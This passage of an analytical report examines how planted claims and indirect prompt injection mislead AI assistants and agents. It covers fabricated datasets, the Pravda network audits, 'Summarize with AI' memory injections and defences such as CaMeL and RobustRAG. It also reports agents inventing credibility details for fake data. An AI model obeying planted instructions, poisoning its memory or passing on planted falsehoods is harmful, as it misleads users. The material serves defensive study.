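The researchers used five topics: immigration and birth rates in Europe, discrimination in hiring, traffic stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on motivation. For each topic, they made two altered versions of a real dataset, one that contradicted what the original showed and one that exaggerated it, and wrote misleading documentation for each. None of the versions contained instructions meant to hijack the agent. They placed one version at a time in a private repository on a popular data-sharing site, and made the repository look public to the agents.

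The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each received an honest request to research a topic, with no mention of the planted dataset. The experiment used three versions of the request and repeated each condition five times, for a total of 450 runs.

The agents retrieved the fabricated dataset in 84.22% of the runs. In 49.56%, the false findings reached the final report without any caveat, which Gyevnár and colleagues count as full success. In another 9.78%, the findings appeared with a caveat or some suspicion about the data. The agents flagged a problem with the dataset in only 6% of the runs, and they usually blamed an error in method rather than deception.

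Full success was most common with Gemini (62.0%), followed by Claude (55.3%) and Codex (31.3%). The direction of the falsehood made no significant difference. These rates are much higher than those for Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4-mini in SearchGEO, although the models and tasks differed. One model in a family may reject claims about an unknown product on a web page while another readily accepts a table of numbers.

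Asking for a detailed critical analysis, rather than making a one-sentence request, reduced the share of reports containing a false conclusion from 61.3% to 26.7%. The agents given the longer request were not reliably better at spotting the fabrication, but they were less likely to retrieve the dataset and more likely to drop it as unsuitable for the analysis.

Some agents added false details that made the fake dataset seem more credible. One reported that the fabricated study had been pre-registered, meaning the researchers had publicly committed to their methods in advance. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed paper citing the real dataset also cited the fake one. When agents retrieved both datasets, they sometimes questioned the methods behind the real data, following criticisms in the fake dataset's documentation. As in CorruptRAG, the correct evidence was in the context, but the planted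 evidence gave the agents a reason to doubt it.

The agents reached the conclusions in these reports through their own calculations. A scientist checking the arithmetic would find no errors, and would have to check where the data came from to find the problem. When Gyevnár and colleagues made the agents audit the origin and consistency of each dataset, full success fell to zero.

The retrieval rate is less certain than the other results. The agents were told to start with a search tool that Gyevnár and colleagues had built to make the private repositories visible, and they might have found the fabricated datasets less often on the open web. The study also used topics on which researchers disagree or the evidence is incomplete. An agent might be harder to mislead about a well-established result in physics, because it would have more knowledge to compare the data with.

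## Cases recorded on the live web

Unlike most researchers who study planted claims, Liu and colleagues put theirs on the public web. Journalists, auditors and security companies have recorded other cases there, from a joke about hot dogs to propaganda about the war in Ukraine. In these cases real assistants searched the live web, but nobody controlled what else was on it.

### The hot-dog champion

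In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. He put himself first, citing an invented championship in South Dakota, and filled the rest of the list with colleagues who had given permission and people he made up. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write, and within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, but Claude was not.

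The article was a planted claim because Germain wrote it for assistants to repeat, and it contained false statements rather than instructions. It is good evidence of cause and effect because the championship never happened, so nobody else had a reason to report the result. Germain had also published an invented list of traffic police officers who were supposedly skilled with hula hoops. When he described it in an interview, Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searched Google and the AI Overview named two of his imaginary officers.

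The subject is so obscure that this case can show only a limited amount. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's data show a flat line for searches on the topic. The number of questions asked, one part of the risk chain, was therefore close to zero, and Germain's article could have misled hardly anyone. The subject also made retrieval and adoption as easy as possible. Anyone who asks which technology journalist is best at eating hot dogs uses the words of Germain's title and assumes that a ranking exists, and no reliable page contradicts him.

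Germain expects assistants to do well on a subject like Plato's main ideas, where many sources agree. He is more worried about product recommendations, breaking news and local businesses. A footbridge closure from last week belongs in this second group.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival article naming herself champion, but an assistant still gave the title to Germain. He thinks this was because his claim had by then also appeared in several blog posts and in his BBC article, which explained that the claim was false. If he is right, even a correction can make an assistant more likely to repeat a planted claim. But this was only one attempt, and Germain's explanation is a guess.

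Germain says companies use the same method on questions that people actually ask. He cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in roughly 44% of cases, relied on a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Such a company may be right, so the figure measures how often ChatGPT relied on self-promotion, not how often it repeated a falsehood. He also found an assistant drawing on a fake study that a company had put online about its own medical product. A planted study like this could affect people's health, but one example can't show how common such pages are.

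### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, is a group of websites that look like independent news outlets and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet few people read it directly. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the state broadcaster RT.

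#### Two audits with very different results

The dispute over the network's influence began with *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and about a third of the answers repeated the story. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a rate of 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city.

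| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Wording of the prompts | One third neutral, one third assuming the claim is true, one third asking for false content | All neutral |
| What counts as a false answer | Repeats the claim, even if it urges caution | Confirms the claim |
| False answers | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers linking to the Pravda network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

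The last row is the closest match between the audits. They differ much less on how often the network's pages turn up than on how often chatbots repeat the falsehood.

Part of this is due to the prompts. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a "malign actor" who wants false content and may try to get around the chatbot's safeguards, which is ordinary misuse because the person asking is not deceived. Another third were leading questions. NewsGuard asked why the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, and six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it.

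NewsGuard's total combines neutral, leading and malign prompts. Suppose chatbots repeated false claims in 10% of answers to neutral prompts, 30% of answers to leading ones and 60% of answers to malign ones. The total would be 33.3%, almost exactly what NewsGuard reported, but someone who asked a neutral question would get a false claim only 10% of the time. The true rate for neutral prompts could be higher. When NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots said or implied that they had.

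The definitions seem to matter less. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting answers as false even when they flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules class such an answer as a debunk, so the accusation looks too strong. But NewsGuard does count an answer as false if it repeats a claim and only advises caution. The Harvard audit classed about ten answers as not supporting the claim, although they cited Pravda pages as one side of "conflicting reports". Adding them to the 21 false answers would raise the rate only from 5% to about 7%.

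The choice of chatbots may also have mattered. In another NewsGuard audit in 2025, on false claims in the news generally, error rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, according to the Ukrainian site Mezha. Alyukov and colleagues did not test Pi, but they did test ChatGPT, which had an error rate of 40% in that audit, so leaving out the weakest chatbots can't account for a rate as low as 5%.

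Timing is another possible cause. Alyukov and colleagues collected their answers on April 22, 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard had published its findings. By then the companies could have corrected the failures, and searches could have returned articles about the false stories. The correction seems to have lasted in at least some cases. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest that November in which ChatGPT and Copilot both dismissed the Truth Social and effigy stories and linked to fact-checkers.

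The Harvard rate is probably the better guide for someone who asks a neutral question, but it is still rough, because 416 answers to 13 questions contain much less information than answers to 416 different questions would.

#### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to Pravda pages to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have published little about, so a search returns whatever else exists. They compared three groups of questions. The first was about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The second came from NewsGuard. The third was about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

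| Questions | Answers | Answers citing the Pravda network |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

One would expect this pattern if legitimate pages crowd out planted ones, as they did in Chang and colleagues' retrieval experiments. The number of citations also varied by assistant. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 and Grok the other six, while ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the network.

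A later audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found a similar pattern in another language. It tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods, and its main result excludes malign prompts. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin answers. The rate varied more by subject, from 20% for claims about the West to 35% for claims about Taiwan. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media report little of Taiwan's local news, so much of what a search finds comes from Chinese state media. But the audit used only five claims on each subject, so the Taiwan claims may have been more plausible.

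#### Whether anyone planted the claims for chatbots

Alyukov and colleagues present data voids as an alternative to "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web with falsehoods so that models will absorb them. They argue that a network trying to exploit voids would focus on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates and republishes all kinds of pro-Kremlin material.

This argument isn't convincing, because a network that publishes millions of articles will cover some subjects nobody else has written about, without having to choose them. A fabricated event also starts out in a void, since reliable outlets don't report things that never happened. Lawfare describes how propagandists exploit this by spreading a story across fringe sites until AI systems pick it up. An assistant can therefore retrieve a page because of a void even when a propagandist planted the page. Alyukov and colleagues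 themselves accept that someone may create a void artificially and that they can't rule out a targeted campaign.

Intent is harder to establish, but it matters because a Pravda page is a planted claim only if the network published it for models to repeat. As evidence of intent, NewsGuard cites the network's huge output and tiny readership, and quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". That remark is evidence only of Dougan's own aims. The network might also publish unread articles to impress its funders, since Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Even the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" wrote only of the network's "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet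 with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

It is also uncertain how many of the false answers came from the network. Of the 21 false answers in the Harvard audit, 14 came from Gemini, which never cited a Pravda page. In NewsGuard's audit, at least 95 of the 151 false answers did not link to a Pravda page. Some of those chatbots may have read the story on another site, learned it in training or gone along with a leading question. When hundreds of sites have repeated a story, an auditor cannot observe what the chatbot would have said without them. Germain's test doesn't have this problem because he invented the contest himself.

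The network's claims can also spread through sites with better reputations. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that posts on Wikipedia and X linking to the network have grown exponentially since February 2022. An assistant that cites a Wikipedia article may therefore repeat a Pravda claim without citing Pravda, and an audit that counted only links to the network would miss it.

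#### Audits in 2026

NewsGuard's general audits cover controversial news of every kind, so they don't isolate claims that someone planted for chatbots. According to NewsGuard, chatbots repeated false claims in the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the increase to chatbots declining fewer questions and gaining access to the web. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for January 2026.

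In late April 2026, *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reported separate results for different kinds of user. Claude had been NewsGuard's most accurate chatbot for a year. On ten pro-Kremlin falsehoods, it repeated the claim in 3 of 20 answers to neutral and leading questions (15%) and 2 of 10 answers to malign prompts (20%). For pro-Iranian falsehoods, the figures were 4 of 20 and 0 of 10. Malign prompts evidently don't always produce more false answers, so one can't correct NewsGuard's 2025 figure simply by assuming that they did.

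The 15% that Marchl and colleagues call a sharp increase is based on only 20 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. In one of those answers, Claude confirmed that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying as they tried to cross the Tisza river into Hungary. It cited a Pravda site and an RT article as support, although the RT article contradicted the claim by giving a total of 45 deaths.

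NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) provides the most useful comparison so far. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. They debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it began correctly, analysed the claim or its source accurately and reached the right conclusion, so the remaining quarter includes "muddled" answers as well as complete failures.

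One of Meta AI's answers shows how much such rules matter. The question was about a supposed report in the French magazine *Le Point* that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The magazine had published no such report. Meta AI presented it as real and noted only in its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. NPR did not count this answer as a debunk, and under NewsGuard's 2025 rules it would count as misinformation.

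NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, which gives some indication of how many people would have been misled without chatbots. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even by this standard, which was lenient towards search, the chatbots left the falsehoods unchallenged less often than the search results did. AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often than the links beneath them. Google's summaries mostly debunked the claims, while Bing's mostly did not.

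These results are evidence against the idea that chatbots are generally worse than search for people who ask about propaganda, but they do not show how searchers' and chatbot users' beliefs compared. A searcher might open the one false link on a page that NPR counted as a success, and a chatbot user never sees the alternatives in a list.

### Instructions found on the web

The Pravda pages and Germain's article influence assistants through the claims they contain. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some companies instead use instructions, which they put behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button is a link that opens an assistant with a message already written. The user expects a summary, but the message also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different messages from 31 companies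 in 14 industries, and says free tools make them easy to produce.

This is prompt injection, much like the poisoned document that a user pastes in, because a company wrote the message and the user agreed only to a summary. The message targets the assistant's memory, the notes that some assistants keep from one conversation and use in later ones. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* explains that a stored instruction can affect unrelated conversations, including ones about health or finance.

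Saving text to memory may also change its form. The original message contains an instruction, which a filter could catch. The saved note might record only that the user trusts a certain company, which looks like an ordinary preference. The model's next answer is then based on a false belief about the user, and the page that caused that belief is no longer in the context.

A biased recommendation misleads the user about why the assistant recommended the company's product, but it is not necessarily misinformation, because the product may be the best. The practice could also make other falsehoods more effective. If a local news site had planted itself as a trusted source, an assistant might later rely on that site's mistaken report about the footbridge rather than on the council's notice.

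Microsoft's count is evidence that ordinary companies are attempting this. It measures how many messages were found, but not how many memories changed or how many users received a biased answer.

#### What the authors of planted instructions want

These cases can't be used to estimate what share of injections aim at misinformation, because they come from different sources and not from a common sample. Microsoft's examples are all promotional because Microsoft was investigating promotion. OpenAI says that most attacks on ChatGPT try to steal secrets, but it is describing attacks on one product. The people who made the recruitment startup's Twitter bot talk nonsense were mostly playing pranks, and the people who hid text in research papers wanted favourable reviews.

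*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) surveys the public web and classifies the instructions by aim, as such a percentage requires. It also examines who introduced them, which may be a site's owner, one of its users or the platform that hosts it. An owner's instruction that AI systems should leave the site alone differs greatly from a stranger's instruction in the comments to report a false claim.

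The survey also covers where the instructions appear in a page, how long they last and whether they work on different versions of the page. Some assistants receive a page's code, while others receive only text extracted from it. Extracting only the visible text would remove instructions like the ones Greshake and colleagues hid in comments. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 pages contain an instruction to give false information, but 800 of them hide it in code that a particular assistant never receives. If the assistant obeys 2% of the rest, four pages could affect its answers, and only when someone's question leads it to them. The number of instructions on the web is therefore a poor measure of the number of false answers.

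The categories can also overlap. An instruction to recommend a worthless medical product is meant to promote the product, but it also results in misinformation. Counting instructions only by their aim would therefore understate how many planted instructions could leave someone with a false belief.

### How many people were misled

The audits estimate how often a chatbot gives a false answer to a chosen question. Estimating how many people receive such answers also requires knowing how many users ask those questions, which is in the companies' records. Google told NPR that NPR's queries were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. The objection is reasonable, and Google could settle it by publishing how often users ask such questions. Alyukov and colleagues have asked AI companies to release aggregated data about what people ask.

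Many people can still ask a rare question. More than two billion people see Google's summaries, so if one in a million of them asked about a particular false story, that would be over 2,000 people.

Visits to the planted pages cannot replace this information. Chapekis and colleagues measured a click rate of about 1% for sources in Google's summaries. At that rate, 955 monthly visitors to a Pravda site could correspond to more than 95,000 people who saw an answer citing it. But all 955 could also have come from social media, with no assistant involved.

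Audits also don't show how chatbots handle planted claims that nobody has noticed. Auditors work from falsehoods that fact-checkers have already identified, so a correction often exists for the chatbot to find. An unnoticed claim has no correction, so chatbots could do worse on such claims than on the ones in the tests.

Even complete records of questions and answers would not show what people believed. Some readers of Meta AI's answer about *Le Point* will have reached the warning in the sixth paragraph, and some will have known the story was false before they asked. To count the people misled, a company would have to identify the answers that used a planted page and then ask their readers what they concluded.

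## Which defences address which problem

Ordinary misuse, prompt injection and planted claims are separate problems, because most defences against one don't work against the others. The table shows how six kinds of defence apply to three of the footbridge cases: the false notice a resident asks for, the planted instruction to report that the bridge is open, and the planted page that states that it is open.

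| Defence | False notice | Planted instruction | Planted claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and account bans | Can stop it at one company | Little effect | Little effect |
| Ranking instructions, marking text, detectors | No effect | Often stop it | Little effect |
| Limits on an agent's actions | No effect | No effect if only the answer changes | No effect |
| Checks on sources | No effect | Stop it only if they exclude the page | Can stop it if better evidence exists |
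| Voting among passages | No effect | Can stop it if honest passages outnumber planted ones | Can stop it if honest passages outnumber planted ones |
| A search engine's spam rules | Little effect | Can remove the page from that engine's results | Can remove the page from that engine's results |

### Refusals, usage rules and bans

Companies counter misuse mainly by acting on the user, through usage rules, refusal training and account bans for people who keep making forbidden requests.

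Refusals work well on obvious requests. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports results for 300 election-related requests that broke its rules and 300 that didn't. Opus 5 declined all of the first group and, without a system prompt, refused only 0.17% of the second. It did less well in 120 longer conversations, responding appropriately in 91% of them. In these, a simulated user gradually escalated towards something forbidden, such as packaging invented election claims as viral content. Real operators also tend to negotiate instead of accepting a refusal.

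Another test gives an idea of how much refusals matter. Anthropic had a version of Opus 5 with reduced safety training run a simulated several-week social media campaign. Its median score was 23.5 out of 32 for discouraging people from voting and 26 for inflaming social divisions. The normal version refused both tasks. Anthropic still thinks a real campaign would need a lot of human direction. Both tasks were also clear violations, whereas a notice about a footbridge might look ordinary.

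A model that resists other jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to those that elicit misinformation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large improvement on a fixed set of jailbreaks, but these covered biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, not false news.

None of these tools helps the walker. The question about the footbridge is innocent, so the company has no reason to refuse it or ban the walker. The stranger who planted the page may not have an account with the company, and even if the company found and banned one, the page would still be online.

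### Ranking instructions, marking text and detecting attacks

Language models do not distinguish instructions from data, and defences against planted instructions try to make them do so. One defence is to train the model to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's rules outrank the user's requests and a web page has no authority. OpenAI does this partly with an automated attacker, which tries an injection in simulation, observes how the target would respond, then refines the attack and tries again (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI trains its models to resist such attacks while still completing the user's task.

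The variety of attacks used in training matters as well as the number. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may repeat the same attack.

Developers can also mark untrusted text, for example by putting it between tags. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking made injection harder. However, if Ye and colleagues are right that models identify the speaker mostly by style, text that imitates a trusted speaker's style can override the marking.

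A detector is a separate program that looks for planted instructions. Anthropic's detectors, which it calls probes, inspect web pages and other tool results before the model acts on them. David C is wary of detectors that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Detectors also flag pages that contain no planted instruction. Suppose one retrieved page in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and a detector flags 90% of those pages and 1% of the rest. Out of a million pages, it would flag 90 that contain an instruction and 9,999 that don't. A system that discarded every flagged page would lose over a hundred pages with no planted instruction for each attack it caught. The council's own notice might be among them, since it probably tells people not to use the bridge and to take another route. Even when the detector is right, discarding the page also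 removes any accurate information on it, such as a guide to local walks.

All three methods do little against a planted claim, which gives the model no order to ignore.

Attackers who adapt to a defence have weakened many published defences.

### How well current models resist planted instructions

The most comparable recent figures come from tests by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It built a benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. The benchmark's attacks are designed to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or spend money. Anthropic used 1,130 of them from 28 scenarios, choosing attacks that had worked on several models. OpenAI later used a set of 1,810 attacks. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

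| Model | Anthropic's report, July 2026 | OpenAI's report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | — |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | — |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different results in the two columns, so figures can't be compared directly across them. The safeguards also differed. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on.

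A single attempt succeeds much less often, 0.2% of the time on Opus 5 and 3.1% on GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who plants text on a public page may get many attempts, one for each agent that reads it.

These attacks were fixed and not tailored to Opus 5. Anthropic also tested the same 40 coding scenarios with an automated attacker that had learned from earlier models, making 200 attempts at each. When Opus 5 could reason before acting, the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios. With the probes on, that fell to four. In web browsing, attacks succeeded at least once in 11 of 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None succeeded with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

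Results in one setting don't predict results in another very well. Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 in the table, but without safeguards, 29.7% of the browsing attempts succeeded against it, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Auto mode reduced both rates to zero.

In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) sees real progress in blocking specific cases but says that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible. According to Nolan, OpenAI also said in December 2025 that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

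For misinformation, the main weakness of these tests is that they count only harmful actions. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes the public contest behind the benchmark, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user, so an instruction that only changed "closed" to "open" would not have counted.

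Opus 5's 2.0% therefore does not measure the chance that a planted instruction will falsify an answer. That chance could be lower, because a hidden command in a web page is a crude attack. It could also be higher, because a false sentence about a footbridge looks less suspicious than a request for someone's passwords. The closest figure is the 0.3% that Chen and colleagues measured for hidden instructions to recommend an invented product, but their instructions were simple and few of the models they tested appear in the table.

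### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Because some attacks will succeed, several designs try to limit the damage. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies a similar idea in more detail. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A "privileged" model writes a plan from the user's request without seeing untrusted text. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. An interpreter program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before each tool call.

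Suppose the walker asks an agent to find out whether the footbridge is open and email the answer to a friend. The privileged model plans three steps: search for the bridge, extract its status and send the status to the friend. The quarantined model reads the stranger's page. If the page contains an order to send the walker's contacts to another address, the plan doesn't change, because the privileged model never reads the order. If the page altered the recipient's address, the interpreter could detect that the new address came from an untrusted page and block the email.

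CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, and the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it. It gives stronger protection than a detector because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

But suppose the page's instruction is to report that the bridge is open. The quarantined model returns "open" as the bridge's status, and the interpreter sends it to the right friend. Every step follows the walker's plan, so the security policy doesn't block the false message. CaMeL, as described, doesn't cover an attack that changes only the content of an answer.

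#### OpenAI's sources and sinks

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer caps refunds instead of expecting the worker to detect every lie.

OpenAI says an attacker needs a "source", a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", something the agent can do that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. A web page can be a source, and sending data to an outsider can be a sink. A safeguard called Safe Url detects when ChatGPT is about to send an outsider information it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and looks for another way to complete the task. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "Watch mode", which asks the user to confirm sensitive actions such as payments.

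Asking the user to confirm works for a payment because they know whether they meant to pay. It wouldn't work for the answer about the footbridge, because the walker doesn't know whether the bridge is open.

#### When the answer is the harm

For misinformation, the sink is the answer itself. Limiting the assistant's other actions doesn't prevent false answers, and removing its ability to answer would remove the reason for using it. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode has the same limitation. It blocks dangerous actions, but an ordinary reply isn't one, so only the probes can stop a planted instruction from producing a false answer.

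Limits on actions help where misinformation depends on an action. The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons, for example, needed assistants to save a note to memory saying that the company was a trusted source. If an assistant asked the user before saving the note, the user would at least see it. Limits would also keep a deceived agent from posting the false claim elsewhere. Fewer people would then be misled, but the original answer would still be wrong.

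### Checking where a claim comes from

Planted claims call for a different check, one on the provenance of the evidence (who published it, when, and how they knew). For the footbridge, an assistant could look for the body that decides whether the bridge is open, compare the dates of the pages, and check whether the page reporting the reopening cites a source. It would prefer the council's notice to an anonymous news item unless the item pointed to a newer council decision.

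There is little direct evidence of how well this works in search assistants. The most encouraging result is from Gyevnár and colleagues, whose agents stopped passing on fabricated datasets without a caveat once they had to audit each dataset's origin and consistency. But a dataset with an invented history is probably easier to check than a short news item, which often has no stated origin.

A familiar web address may have a new owner. Google's spam policies describe people who buy expired addresses to benefit from the previous owner's reputation, for example by selling medical products on a site that once belonged to a medical charity. Google also says it generally assumes a new page is as good as the rest of its site. That is reasonable for most pages, but it could help someone who gets a false article onto a respected site.

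It is even harder to check whether sources are independent. An assistant can follow citations and look for shared wording, dates or authors, but a careful stranger can write three pages with no visible overlap. Chen and colleagues' warning to look for two or three independent sources did not weaken their most successful attack on Gemini 3 Flash.

#### The cost of filtering sources

An assistant could avoid much of the misinformation planted in its sources by using only those it already trusts, but it would lose any useful information they leave out. In a hypothetical case, people ask an assistant 1,000 questions about local paths. Official sites answer 600 of them, and only forums and hiking blogs cover the other 400. If planted claims would have made 5% of those 400 answers false, excluding forums and blogs would prevent 20 false answers but lose up to 380 useful ones.

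The right choice depends on the subject. Losing 380 answers to avoid 20 bad ones seems excessive for muddy paths, but it might be justified for drug doses. Overall quality scores may hide this loss, as Zhang and colleagues argued after blocking sites with user-written content.

A filter also gives more influence to the sources it allows. If the council forgets to update its notice after the repairs, an assistant limited to official sites will keep sending walkers on a detour, even if hikers have posted that they crossed this morning.

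### A vote among passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, a defence that separates the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer the question from each group alone, and combines the answers. This "isolate-then-aggregate" method doesn't require deciding which passages to trust. In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the passages together, so an instruction in one planted passage can lead it to disregard the rest. Under RobustRAG, a planted passage can affect only its own group's answer.

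The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages about the footbridge and puts each in its own group. Before any attack, five report the closure and five don't mention it. The total stays at ten, so each planted passage replaces one of these.

| Planted passages | Votes for "closed" | Votes for "open" | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
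| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Closed |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Closed |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Tie |
| 6 | 4 at most | 6 | 0 | Open |

Five honest votes beat three planted ones, whatever the planted passages contain. With six planted passages, there is room for only four honest ones, too few to outvote them.

We can use this reasoning to prove that some answers are safe. If the attacker may plant k′ of the k passages, k − k′ honest passages remain. When the leading answer among those is ahead of the next by more than k′ votes, no set of k′ planted passages can change the result. In the second row of the table, "closed" has five honest votes and "open" has none, so the lead of five is greater than k′ = 3.

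Honest mistakes weaken the guarantee. Suppose the two passages with no answer were instead outdated pages, like the hiking club's, that say the bridge is open. The honest lead would be 5 − 2 = 3, so the three planted votes would produce a tie.

#### Combining answers in words

A plain vote works for multiple-choice questions but not for free text, because it would count similar answers such as "the bridge is closed" and "no access until May" as different. Xiang and colleagues offer two alternatives for free text.

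In the first method, the system extracts keywords from each group's answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. A passage that repeats a word a hundred times still adds only one to that word's count. The model then writes a final answer from the common keywords without seeing the passages again.

The second method works one token at a time. For each group, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across groups. Since no probability can exceed 1, a planted passage has limited influence on the total. If the top two tokens' totals are too close, the system can use the token the model would choose without any retrieved text.

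On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, against 69% for ordinary RAG. Xiang and colleagues could prove that its answers to 38% of the questions would stay correct under attack, a guarantee ordinary RAG did not have. In tests, RobustRAG cut attack success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

Those attacks included both PoisonedRAG's false claims and planted instructions. Voting is therefore a partial exception to the separation between the two, because limiting each passage's influence works whether the passage contains a false claim or an instruction. Voting doesn't prevent the false notice, which the resident can get without any retrieved passages.

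#### Where voting fails

The method depends on planted passages being a minority. Xiang and colleagues mainly tested it with one planted passage in ten, arguing that an attacker is unlikely to control most of a search engine's top results. That is plausible for a well-covered subject, but the footbridge may have only one relevant genuine page, the council's notice, and three planted pages would outnumber it. A later method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), combines the evidence from several samples of three passages. Its default test has one planted text among eight.

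A vote also ignores who published each page, so the council's notice counts the same as an anonymous blog, although a sensible reader would give the notice far more weight. Xiang and colleagues leave out search rank and dates because attackers can manipulate them. An assistant could give official sources extra votes, but it would then depend on provenance checks again.

Isolation has other drawbacks. With ten groups and the keyword method, the model runs eleven times to answer one question. With smaller groups, the model also sees fewer passages at once, so it may miss an answer that requires facts from two passages. Larger groups reduce this problem but leave fewer votes, and with a single group RobustRAG becomes ordinary RAG. The experiments used Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which are now old, so current models might do better or worse.

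### Google's spam rules

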